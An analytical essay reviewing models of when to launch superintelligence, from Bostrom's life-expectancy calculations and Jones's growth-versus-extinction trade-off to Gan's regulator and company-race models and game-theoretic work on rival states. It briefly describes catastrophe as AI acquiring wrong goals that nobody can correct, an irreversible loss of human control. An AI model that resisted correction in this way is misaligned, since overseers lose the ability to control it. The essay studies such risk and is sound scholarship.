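
Bostrom also gives a general version. Let *m*₀ and *q*₀ be the mortality hazard and quality of life before the launch, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ their values after it. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if *x* is below 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

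The threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, because ageing turns out to be too hard to stop, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those lives are also twice as good, it rises to 67 percent.

Impatience matters nearly as much. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before it because it comes later, an expected 40 years is worth 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, and an expected 1,400 is worth 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, and the threshold for launching now rather than never falls to about 44 percent. The paper doesn't state this threshold, but it follows from its formula for discounted life-years.

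The acceptable risk could be 97, 44 or 33 percent, depending on one assumption about medicine and another about patience. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), Bostrom spoke in November of lifespans of 1,200 to 1,400 years, but stressed that the estimate is hypothetical. It depends on the medical assumption that deaths from ageing can be eliminated, and no clinical evidence shows that they can. The paper calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. This is a fair argument, but it is relevant only if ageing is curable.

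Pierson points out that clinical trials can't run at the speed of a computer, but that delay makes little difference here. If the treatments took ten years to reach people after a successful launch, the threshold would fall only from 97 to 96 percent. Unequal access is a harder problem. If one person in five got the treatment and the rest lived as they do now, the average would still be 312 years and the threshold 87 percent, but four-fifths of humanity would have risked their lives without gaining any extra years.

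### How long to wait

Launching today and never launching are rarely the only options. In Bostrom's next model, safety research makes launching less risky over time. The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *r*.

Waiting a little longer has a benefit and a cost. If the current risk is *p*, another year of research lowers it by about *r* × *p*. But a share *m*₀ of the population dies during that year, and each of those people would have had a 1 − *p* chance of surviving a launch. The year that people live through while waiting also counts for something, but it is only 1/1,400 of the prize, which is the same number as *m*₁. The benefit and the cost are equal when *rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), which gives a best risk at launch of

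*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The best wait is the time that the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to this level:

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and waiting only costs lives.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. Then *r* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and *m*₀ is 1/40, or 0.025. The best risk at launch is 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or about 19 percent, which takes about 9.4 years to reach. Waiting another year at that point would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is also about two points.

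Life expectancy under this plan is about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching at once and 40 for never launching. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would die during the wait.

A starting risk of 50 percent is not an extreme assumption. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the view of Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That is not quite the same risk, because a disaster need not kill everyone. Christiano wants a pause in frontier research on algorithms until security and alignment have caught up.

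There is no comparable estimate of how fast safety research lowers the risk, and the best wait depends on that rate. Very slow and very fast progress both shorten it. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best under the formula, because a year's wait would remove half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of people died. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the best wait is just under four years and the risk at launch is 3 percent. The longest waits come from high starting risks and fairly slow progress, but at 10 percent a year the best wait is only about 16 years even if the risk starts at 99 percent.

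The model is biased towards haste because it assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, the constant rate that leaves an average of 40 years to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Most people alive today are young and will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a wait of about 20 years and a risk at launch of about 6 percent. The right wait for this case is between 9 and 20 years, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

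### Better lives, impatience and caution

Bostrom's appendices add assumptions to the model. The table uses the same case, with a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. The waiting times come from Bostrom, and the risks at launch are calculated from them.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
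| People discount later years by 3 percent a year | 11.3 years | 15 percent |
| Discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25 percent |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 21 percent |
| Discounting, and life after launch is ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32 percent |

Discounting lengthens the optimal wait before launching advanced AI if quality of life would stay the same afterward, because most of the benefit is centuries away while the danger of the launch is immediate. In that case, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. If quality of life would double, for example, the same increase in the discount rate shortens the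 wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people in this case should still wait more than three years, until the risk fell to about 34 percent. Once the benefit is large enough, only the chance of living to receive it matters, and waiting improves that chance as long as safety research lowers the risk faster than people die or lose interest.

The fourth row accounts for most people's unwillingness to take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Bostrom uses a standard economic formula in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, and he bases the rate of decline on studies of how patients value length of life. The resulting aversion to risk is fairly mild, since it implies that someone would accept a 40 percent chance of instant death for a 60 percent chance of doubling the value of the rest of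 their life. Many people would surely refuse that gamble, and the table's waits are too short for them.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will also work on it. Once they have the system, they can test it directly under restrictions and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into a first phase, in which developers build the system, and a second, in which they delay launching it.

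He assumes that safety improves very rapidly for the first weeks or months of the second phase, then quickly for about another year. Progress then returns to its earlier pace for several years, as researchers run out of easy problems, and finally becomes very slow. For a wide range of starting risks, the best plan is to hold back the finished system for a few months to a few years.

If people can also choose how long the first phase lasts, it is often better to shorten it and still pause afterward, a plan Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent, falls by 5 percent a year while developers are building the system, and falls by 70 percent in the first year after they finish. Ten years of building followed by a one-year pause brings the risk down to 9 percent. Two years of building and the same pause brings it down to 13.5 percent. The extra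 eight years lower the risk by 4.5 percentage points, but 18 percent of people would die during them at the model's death rate, and about 6 percent at the actual one.

The two halves of this advice depend on each other. If developers in the example skipped the pause, they would launch at a risk of 45 percent after hurrying through the first phase, but 30 percent after taking ten years. More people would survive overall with the slower approach, even at the model's high death rate. Anyone who uses the paper to argue for speed now is relying on someone to stop later, when a finished system would be most valuable and pressure from competitors would probably be strongest.

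In Bostrom's model, the safety tests take place during this second phase. Passing one test lowers the developer's estimate of the risk to about 20 percent, passing a second in a row lowers it to 12 percent, and passing a third lowers it to 9 percent, ignoring any improvements made between tests. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but are poor at separating a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Because their timing depends on safety progress, they are about five weeks apart when safety is improving by 90 percent a year and about two years apart when it is improving by 10 percent. This is another reason to pause early in the second phase and keep the pause short. The developer usually launches within a year or two unless the system turns out to be very dangerous.

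The death rate might also change while people wait. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise it than lower it at first, since weapons can spread faster than new medicines can get through trials. A higher death rate shortens the best pause, while a treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would lengthen it. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years with about the same risk of dying as in a ten-year wait at the current death rate, because they would face five years at that rate and 45 at roughly a tenth of it.

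Some readers complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a treatment is. This omission matters because a decent chance of one within thirty years would give most young people a reason to wait. Others asked about preserving the brains of people who die so that future technology could revive them. The online post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* proposes this, starting from the same dilemma between letting people die and risking everyone. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thought there was some chance that existing preservation methods already work, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

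### Who should want to hurry

Individuals differ widely from the average. If an 80-year-old has a 6 percent chance of dying each year, the formula for the 50 percent case gives a best wait of about three years and a risk at launch of 36 percent. For a younger person with a 1 percent chance, it gives a wait of 17 years and a risk of 8 percent. Each person's chance of dying rises with age, which would bring both launch dates forward, but the dates would still be many years apart.

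Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not be able to wait for better odds. On a *prioritarian* view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, this is a reason for everyone to move faster. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

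It is less clear whether the old are worse off than the young. They are if we count the years people have left, but not if we count the years they have already had. Bostrom rejects the second measure. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old would both die at 30, and a treatment would let one of them live to 50, the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. He finds it more plausible to count total lifespan. In rich countries this also favours speed, because children can expect decades of medical progress and will probably live longer in total than people who are now around 80.

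Bostrom also considers a view he calls the "full cup", that about seventy years is a complete life and more adds little. This view would favour a much later launch, because old people would gain little from longer lives and young people would risk losing part of their first seventy years. He suspects that people find it attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

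This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the prioritarian case for speed still looks weaker than he suggests. He decides who is worst off by looking at how people's lives would go without superintelligence. But if the launch fails, the worst off are the children who die in it, with shorter lives than almost anyone now gets. A prioritarian who gives them extra weight has a reason to wait.

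Concern for family doesn't clearly favour an earlier or a later launch. Grandparents may want a later one for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### How a pause could backfire

The models assume that somebody can simply set the launch date. In practice, a delay would require campaigns, laws and treaties. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways these could do harm, in addition to postponing the benefits and possibly becoming permanent.

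A push to pause AI development could backfire in several ways that would waste the public's willingness to act. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. If campaigners demand a pause, don't get one, and no catastrophe follows, they lose credibility. Politicians might respond with badly designed rules that slow useful applications and keep safety staff busy with paperwork without addressing the serious risks.

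A pause could also lead developers to continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would push research into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Even the demand for a pause could intensify the race by persuading governments that AI is strategically vital. Under an international agreement, countries might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and the accusations could lead to conflict.

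Other effects are political and economic. A recession caused by the pause could make people more pessimistic and more hostile to one another. Enforcing the pause might require surveillance that continues after it is no longer needed. Some activists could turn to violence, and AI companies under attack might unite defensively and sideline the researchers who worry about safety.

Finally, a pause could leave the world in more danger. People would spend longer exposed to the risks of weaker AI systems, and to threats unrelated to AI, without the help that superintelligence might give. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers were not allowed to train new systems, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended. Suppose these improvements doubled the effective computing power per dollar every year. After a five-year pause, developers could go straight to a system trained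 with 32 times as much effective computing power on the same budget, without having learned from the systems in between.

All of these are possible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, and one could easily write an equally long list of the side effects of racing. Some of the items apply only to certain kinds of pause. A short pause by a leading company needs no surveillance system, and a treaty that covers military projects doesn't push research into the army. One reader thought the worry about pausing too early fitted 2023 better than 2026. Bostrom grants that calls for a pause could do good even if they fail, for example by increasing funding for safety research. The list is most useful to people designing a pause, who can check which of the failures their plan would avoid.

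### The gamble and the people it leaves out

The most common objection to the paper is that it gives no weight to future generations. Some critics found this so implausible that they saw no point in working out its implications. One wrote that an earlier generation that reasoned the same way would have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. For people with 40 years left to live and 1,400 to gain, even a 4 percent chance of success would have been enough to justify the risk.

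Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it helps to examine the parts separately. He had planned a second analysis that would count future people, but set it aside because the paper was already long.

One reader tested how much the results depend on this omission by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. In the case where the risk starts at 50 percent, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 to about 20 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 percent. Life expectancy changes slowly for launch dates near the one that maximizes it, so even a modest concern for future people makes the wait much longer. Anyone with that concern would be wrong to treat the paper's dates as even roughly right.

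A related complaint rests only on the interests of people alive now. A commenter pointed out that they want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes and that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis. He also thought AI might help people understand the world better than they do now.

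The strength of that wish is disputed. Governments plan centuries ahead when they bury nuclear waste, which suggests that they care what happens after everyone now alive has died. But birth rates are falling, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who were asked in the most direct way didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Even so, someone who doesn't rate extinction as uniquely bad would still reject the paper's dates if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy.

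Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then exactly as good as the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but it is the better of the two for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the survivors could have descendants.

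He replied that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises average life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance. He also said that random killing would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, whereas everyone would share the same fate if the technology went ahead.

These replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them accepts most of the objection's premises. If rights and fairness can rule out a deal that maximises life expectancy, showing that a launch maximises life expectancy doesn't settle whether anyone may go ahead with it. The later models have the same problem, since a launch at 19 percent risk has the same effect on average life expectancy as killing about 1.5 billion people for certain.

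The models also assume that failure means death and that survivors live well. Some readers thought it more likely that a small group would control the technology and treat everyone else badly. If survival could be worse than death, the acceptable risk of a failed launch is lower and there is more reason to delay.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that people should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from the person-affecting view. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if there may be no time for the second paper. He dreads the paper's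 effect on people like Amodei, who already has strong motives to press on.

Häggström overstates how far the paper favours haste. He points out that it sometimes recommends immediate launch at a 95 percent risk of catastrophe. But in the model without discounting, this happens only if safety research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year, which makes waiting almost useless. In less extreme cases, such as the one that starts with a 50 percent risk, the best choice in the same model is to wait for years. His complaint about presentation is stronger. Readers will remember the surgery analogy and the slogan about the harbour, neither of which mentions the person-affecting view. Bostrom accepted in the online discussion that people might quote the paper loosely.

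Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't address consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that his calculations leave open who ought to decide. The calculations do leave that open, but a patient can refuse surgery after reading the analysis, and the paper offers no equivalent for people who would refuse superintelligence.

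Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Besides future people, it leaves out the moral status of digital minds and several stranger possibilities that he considers important, such as the idea that we live in a simulation. It also treats the launch as a single event, although companies may release increasingly capable systems over several years. He advises readers not to dwell on the specific numbers.

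## How much catastrophic risk economic models accept

Bostrom's life-expectancy model accounts for higher incomes only through a rough guess about how good life would be after a launch. Economists can be more specific because they have estimates of how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. They can use these to calculate how much extra income would make up for a given chance that AI kills everyone.

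US agencies value preventing a death at $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, about six times the roughly $40,000 an average American consumes in a year.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare and must choose how long to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year also carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. When the planner switches the AI off, both the growth and the danger stop, so people forgo the growth that running it longer would have brought.

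In a model where each additional year of running an AI raises consumption by 10 percent but adds a 1 percent chance of losing all future years, the planner should run the AI until the expected loss equals the gain. This happens when *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, reaches 10. In general, the AI should run until *v* equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Today *v* is about 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar.

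How fast *v* rises depends on *diminishing marginal utility*, the tendency of each extra dollar to add less welfare than the one before. Jones uses a standard formula for the welfare from consuming an amount *c* in a year:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*).

If *γ* is 1, the second term becomes ln *c*. The number *γ* controls how quickly extra consumption loses value and also measures aversion to risk. The constant *ū* sets how much better being alive is than being dead, which has a value of zero. Jones chooses *ū* so that *v* is 6 at today's average American consumption, where *c* is 1.

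| *γ* | Welfare from consuming *c* | Best running time | Consumption afterward | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner should never turn the AI on, whichever value of *γ* is right. The growth rate divided by the risk is then 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so nobody could rule out the change that cuts the most optimistic row of the table from 40 years to none.

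### Why more income is not enough

When *γ* is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich they already are. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. Welfare then rises from 6 today to 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, but it never exceeds 7.

Even infinite consumption would therefore raise welfare by only a sixth. If the alternative were today's income forever, the planner should accept at most a 1 in 7 (14 percent) chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But incomes would also grow without AI, and at the ordinary rate of 2 percent a year the limit falls to about 7 percent. Jones (2025) put the point less formally in slides from November: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone."

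Most estimates of *γ* from people's behaviour are above 1. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt values of 1 or less: they imply that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

The same formula implies that poorer people should accept more risk from AI than richer people. With *γ* at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone who consumes half the American average should want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should never want it turned on. Most of the world's people consume less than the average American, so a planner acting for all of them would tolerate more risk than the table shows, provided the growth reached them.

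### Why longer lives reverse the result

In Jones's second model, the planner makes a single choice. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows faster, and the yearly death rate may fall by half, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Launching the AI carries a one-time chance of extinction, and the table gives the highest chance the planner should accept.

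| *γ* | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent | 27 percent |

For the cautious planner with *γ* at 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from about 2 percent to more than a quarter, while infinite consumption makes little difference. This is because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In this model, only a person's total chance of dying matters, whether from cancer or an AI catastrophe.

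Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate rather than higher income. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year, on top of the 1 percent annual chance of dying. A constant level of welfare *u* is then worth *u* ÷ 0.02, or 50*u*, without AI, and *u* ÷ 0.015, or about 67*u*, if AI halves the death rate. The planner should accept a 25 percent risk to move from 50*u* to 67*u*, even if nobody gets richer.

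That calculation assumes that medicine would not improve without the dangerous AI. If ordinary research or safer AI would lower the death rate to 0.75 percent anyway, the advanced AI would raise the total only from 57*u* to 67*u*, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 14 percent. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on how much of the medical progress requires the dangerous system.

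Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with *γ* at 2, since more is at stake. But if the death rate also halves, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure is less convincing than it looks because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a population that grows faster forever, and most of the gain comes from the extra people. In another example, where the number of births each year is fixed, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of only 50 percent.

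### When there are more choices

Jones's first planner must choose between dangerous growth and no growth. In an online extension of *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden (2024) instead lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off. In one case, this cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety research before running an AI that would raise growth to 30 percent. The pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent but delays the growth. It improves total welfare only if diminishing returns are weak and either the future is discounted lightly or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The largest gain is about 3 percent, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent. Strong diminishing returns probably count against the pause because the planner would run the AI only briefly,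 so a slightly lower yearly risk would have little benefit.

Spending, like delay, can make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and estimates what share of income should go to making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. In the main case, where the risk is 1 percent over ten years and half of it can be removed, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across many random combinations of inputs, the best level averages more than 8 percent, even without counting future generations.

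These figures depend on a guess about how much safety spending would reduce the risk. The main case assumes that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the risk that can be removed. If spending is much less effective than that and the risk is low, the best amount to spend can be zero. But a society that spends almost nothing on safety shouldn't assume it has to accept the present level of risk to get the benefits.

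### Binder's rule

A rule that Binder proposed in 2021 leaves out income. Delaying the launch of a superintelligence makes the launch safer, but humanity could go extinct from another cause, such as an engineered disease or a nuclear war, before it has a superintelligence to protect it. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

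For example, if a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well and a launch next year would have an 82 percent chance, waiting raises the chance of success by a relative 2.5 percent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless humanity has more than about a 2.5 percent chance of going extinct during that year.

In Binder's model, if the launch risk falls by 10 percent of its value each year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, it is best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes about 38 years. Bostrom's model gives 9.4 years for the same starting risk and rate of progress. The two formulas are nearly identical, but Bostrom counts the deaths of 2.5 percent of people each year as the harm of waiting, while Binder counts a 0.1 percent annual chance that everyone dies. Almost the whole difference therefore comes from whether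 ordinary deaths count as a harm of delay.

Binder's rule also implies that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous it is. Even a small constant risk makes extinction certain in the end, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. Like some of the arguments about stagnation, this assumes that nothing else could make humanity safe.

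Some actors would launch much sooner than the rule recommends for humanity. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war should, for its own sake, launch once the risk falls to about 9 percent. If researchers published a technique that cut the launch risk from 15 to 5 percent, that government might launch instead of waiting, although humanity would do better if it waited until the risk fell to 1 percent.

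### Planners who would not build it

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach far more cautious conclusions than Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025. They compare a world in which people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI runs the economy and growth could be 5 to 40 percent. Refusing AI means giving up the extra consumption. The danger in accepting it is that the AI has the wrong goals from the start, or that its goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them.

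With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, a planner with *γ* at 1 should accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. At 1.5, the limit falls to 0.28 percent (the paper's text says 0.0028 percent, but its table of results lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent). At 2, it is about 1 in 87,000. A planner with *γ* at 2 would refuse to build the AI under almost any estimate of the danger that AI researchers have given.

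Delayed disasters are also hard to accept. If AI is certain to cause extinction on a known date, the planner with *γ* at 1.5 should build it only if that date is at least 196 years away. If the danger instead rises as the economy grows, that planner should build it only if the danger rises extremely slowly.

With *γ* at 2, Jones's risk limit for 10 percent growth is thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, although both papers use nearly the same formula for welfare. The limits differ because the papers value life today differently. Jones estimates its value from what people pay to avoid dying. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at bare subsistence is worth no more than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. Welfare can then rise by only about one part in 47,000, however rich people become.

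Their assumption also implies that, with *γ* at 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. Nobody behaves as though life were worth that much. With *γ* at 1, the implied value is about 11, which is at least close to the evidence. The most extreme limits in the paper are therefore poor guides to how much risk people should accept. The general finding that strong diminishing returns make people cautious still holds, because Jones also gets it with a realistic value of life.

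In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI raises consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, so the model leaves out the benefit that matters most in Jones's. They also warn that a few politicians and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks may decide whether to launch AI. A planner with *γ* at or below 1 may describe those people better than it describes the public.

### Pacing when nobody knows how well safety research works

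In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers a regulator who promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late. The regulator sets the deadline because a foreign rival might otherwise catch up.

Most of the numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. To stay under the risk ceiling, safety research would have to make the final system 57 times less dangerous, which would take about 17 months if a company put all its computing power into safety.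 The deadline allows 30 months in total, so meeting it while staying under the ceiling is possible only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

Gan's main plan is for the company to spend an initial period only on safety and then carry out the development it would have done at full speed. This timetable is easier to meet because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario. A company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for research that would originally have used half, and it can put the rest into more safety work.

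If safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the company can finish the initial period in 7.5 months, and customers lose only 4.1 percent over five years.

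Gan doesn't convert lost services into risk, so the model can't show whether a 13 percent loss is justified. The loss looks small by most standards for a cut of 67 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe, but the measure of customer services doesn't count lives, and a patient waiting for a cure would lose more than a customer waiting for a subscription. The result depends above all on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

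### Races between companies

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three companies competing to finish the same stretch of development. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and run a 4.1 percent risk.

A delay postpones each company's profits and makes it less likely to win the commercial prize for finishing early. The loss from postponed profits is small. If that were the only loss, a company that discounts its profits by 0.25 percent a month and bears only a third of the danger it creates would slow down whenever another month removed at least 0.75 percentage points of cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risks. At racing speed, another month would remove 8.3 points. In the model, only the fear of losing the prize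 can explain why the companies don't take the extra month.

That explanation partly follows from an assumption, because Gan sets the companies' sensitivity to the prize at whatever level makes them put half their computing power into research, as the scenario assumes. The contest also matters less when the assumed danger is less extreme. Removing it closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, but 69 percent if that risk is 25 percent. These shares fall to 65 and 44 percent when averaged with the shares found by making each company bear all the danger it creates before removing the contest.

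A race like this could make companies hurry even if nobody else gained much from their speed. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company gains as much as before from going faster.

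The common rule is good for the companies, but not necessarily for everyone. It leaves out customers' gains from earlier AI, which would favour a pace faster than 69 months, and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour a slower one.

### Rival states

Governments might also race for fear of coming second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both states. If one state pauses, the other may win and gain a lasting advantage.

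In a simplified example, one state has paused and the other must choose whether to pause or race. If it pauses, it has an even chance of winning. If it races, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and, if that is avoided, a 90 percent chance that it wins. Count a safe victory as 1 and defeat as 0. Pausing is then worth 0.5, and racing is worth 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765, minus 15 percent of the harm from catastrophe. The second state should pause if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 1.8 times as bad as victory is good. If the loser would still get half the benefits, for example because cures spread across borders, that threshold falls to about 0.4.

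A state that takes extinction seriously should easily pass either threshold, so a moratorium can be in its own interest. But the result depends on how much harm each government perceives. If both perceive enough harm, each pauses regardless of what the other does. At intermediate levels, either each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leading state pauses while the lagging one races to overtake it. If both perceive little harm, they race.

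Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters and opinion polls. These are weak evidence of what governments believe, since leaders often ignore both. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence, though that doesn't affect the mathematics. A more important limitation is that the model assumes a pause removes all the danger. A real moratorium that left a 5 percent risk would be less attractive.

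### Withholding a model's weights

A company that has finished a model can still delay its benefits by withholding its *weights*, the numbers people need to run it on their own computers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares controlled access with several kinds of release. Withholding forgoes the general benefits of open models, such as privacy and competition, and the protection that defenders would have built with them.

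When a model's weights are withheld, sophisticated attackers may steal them or find a foreign substitute, while volunteers who maintain security software may have to wait. In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year, 61 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have one. Releasing the weights at the start would therefore have given access to the remaining 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders.

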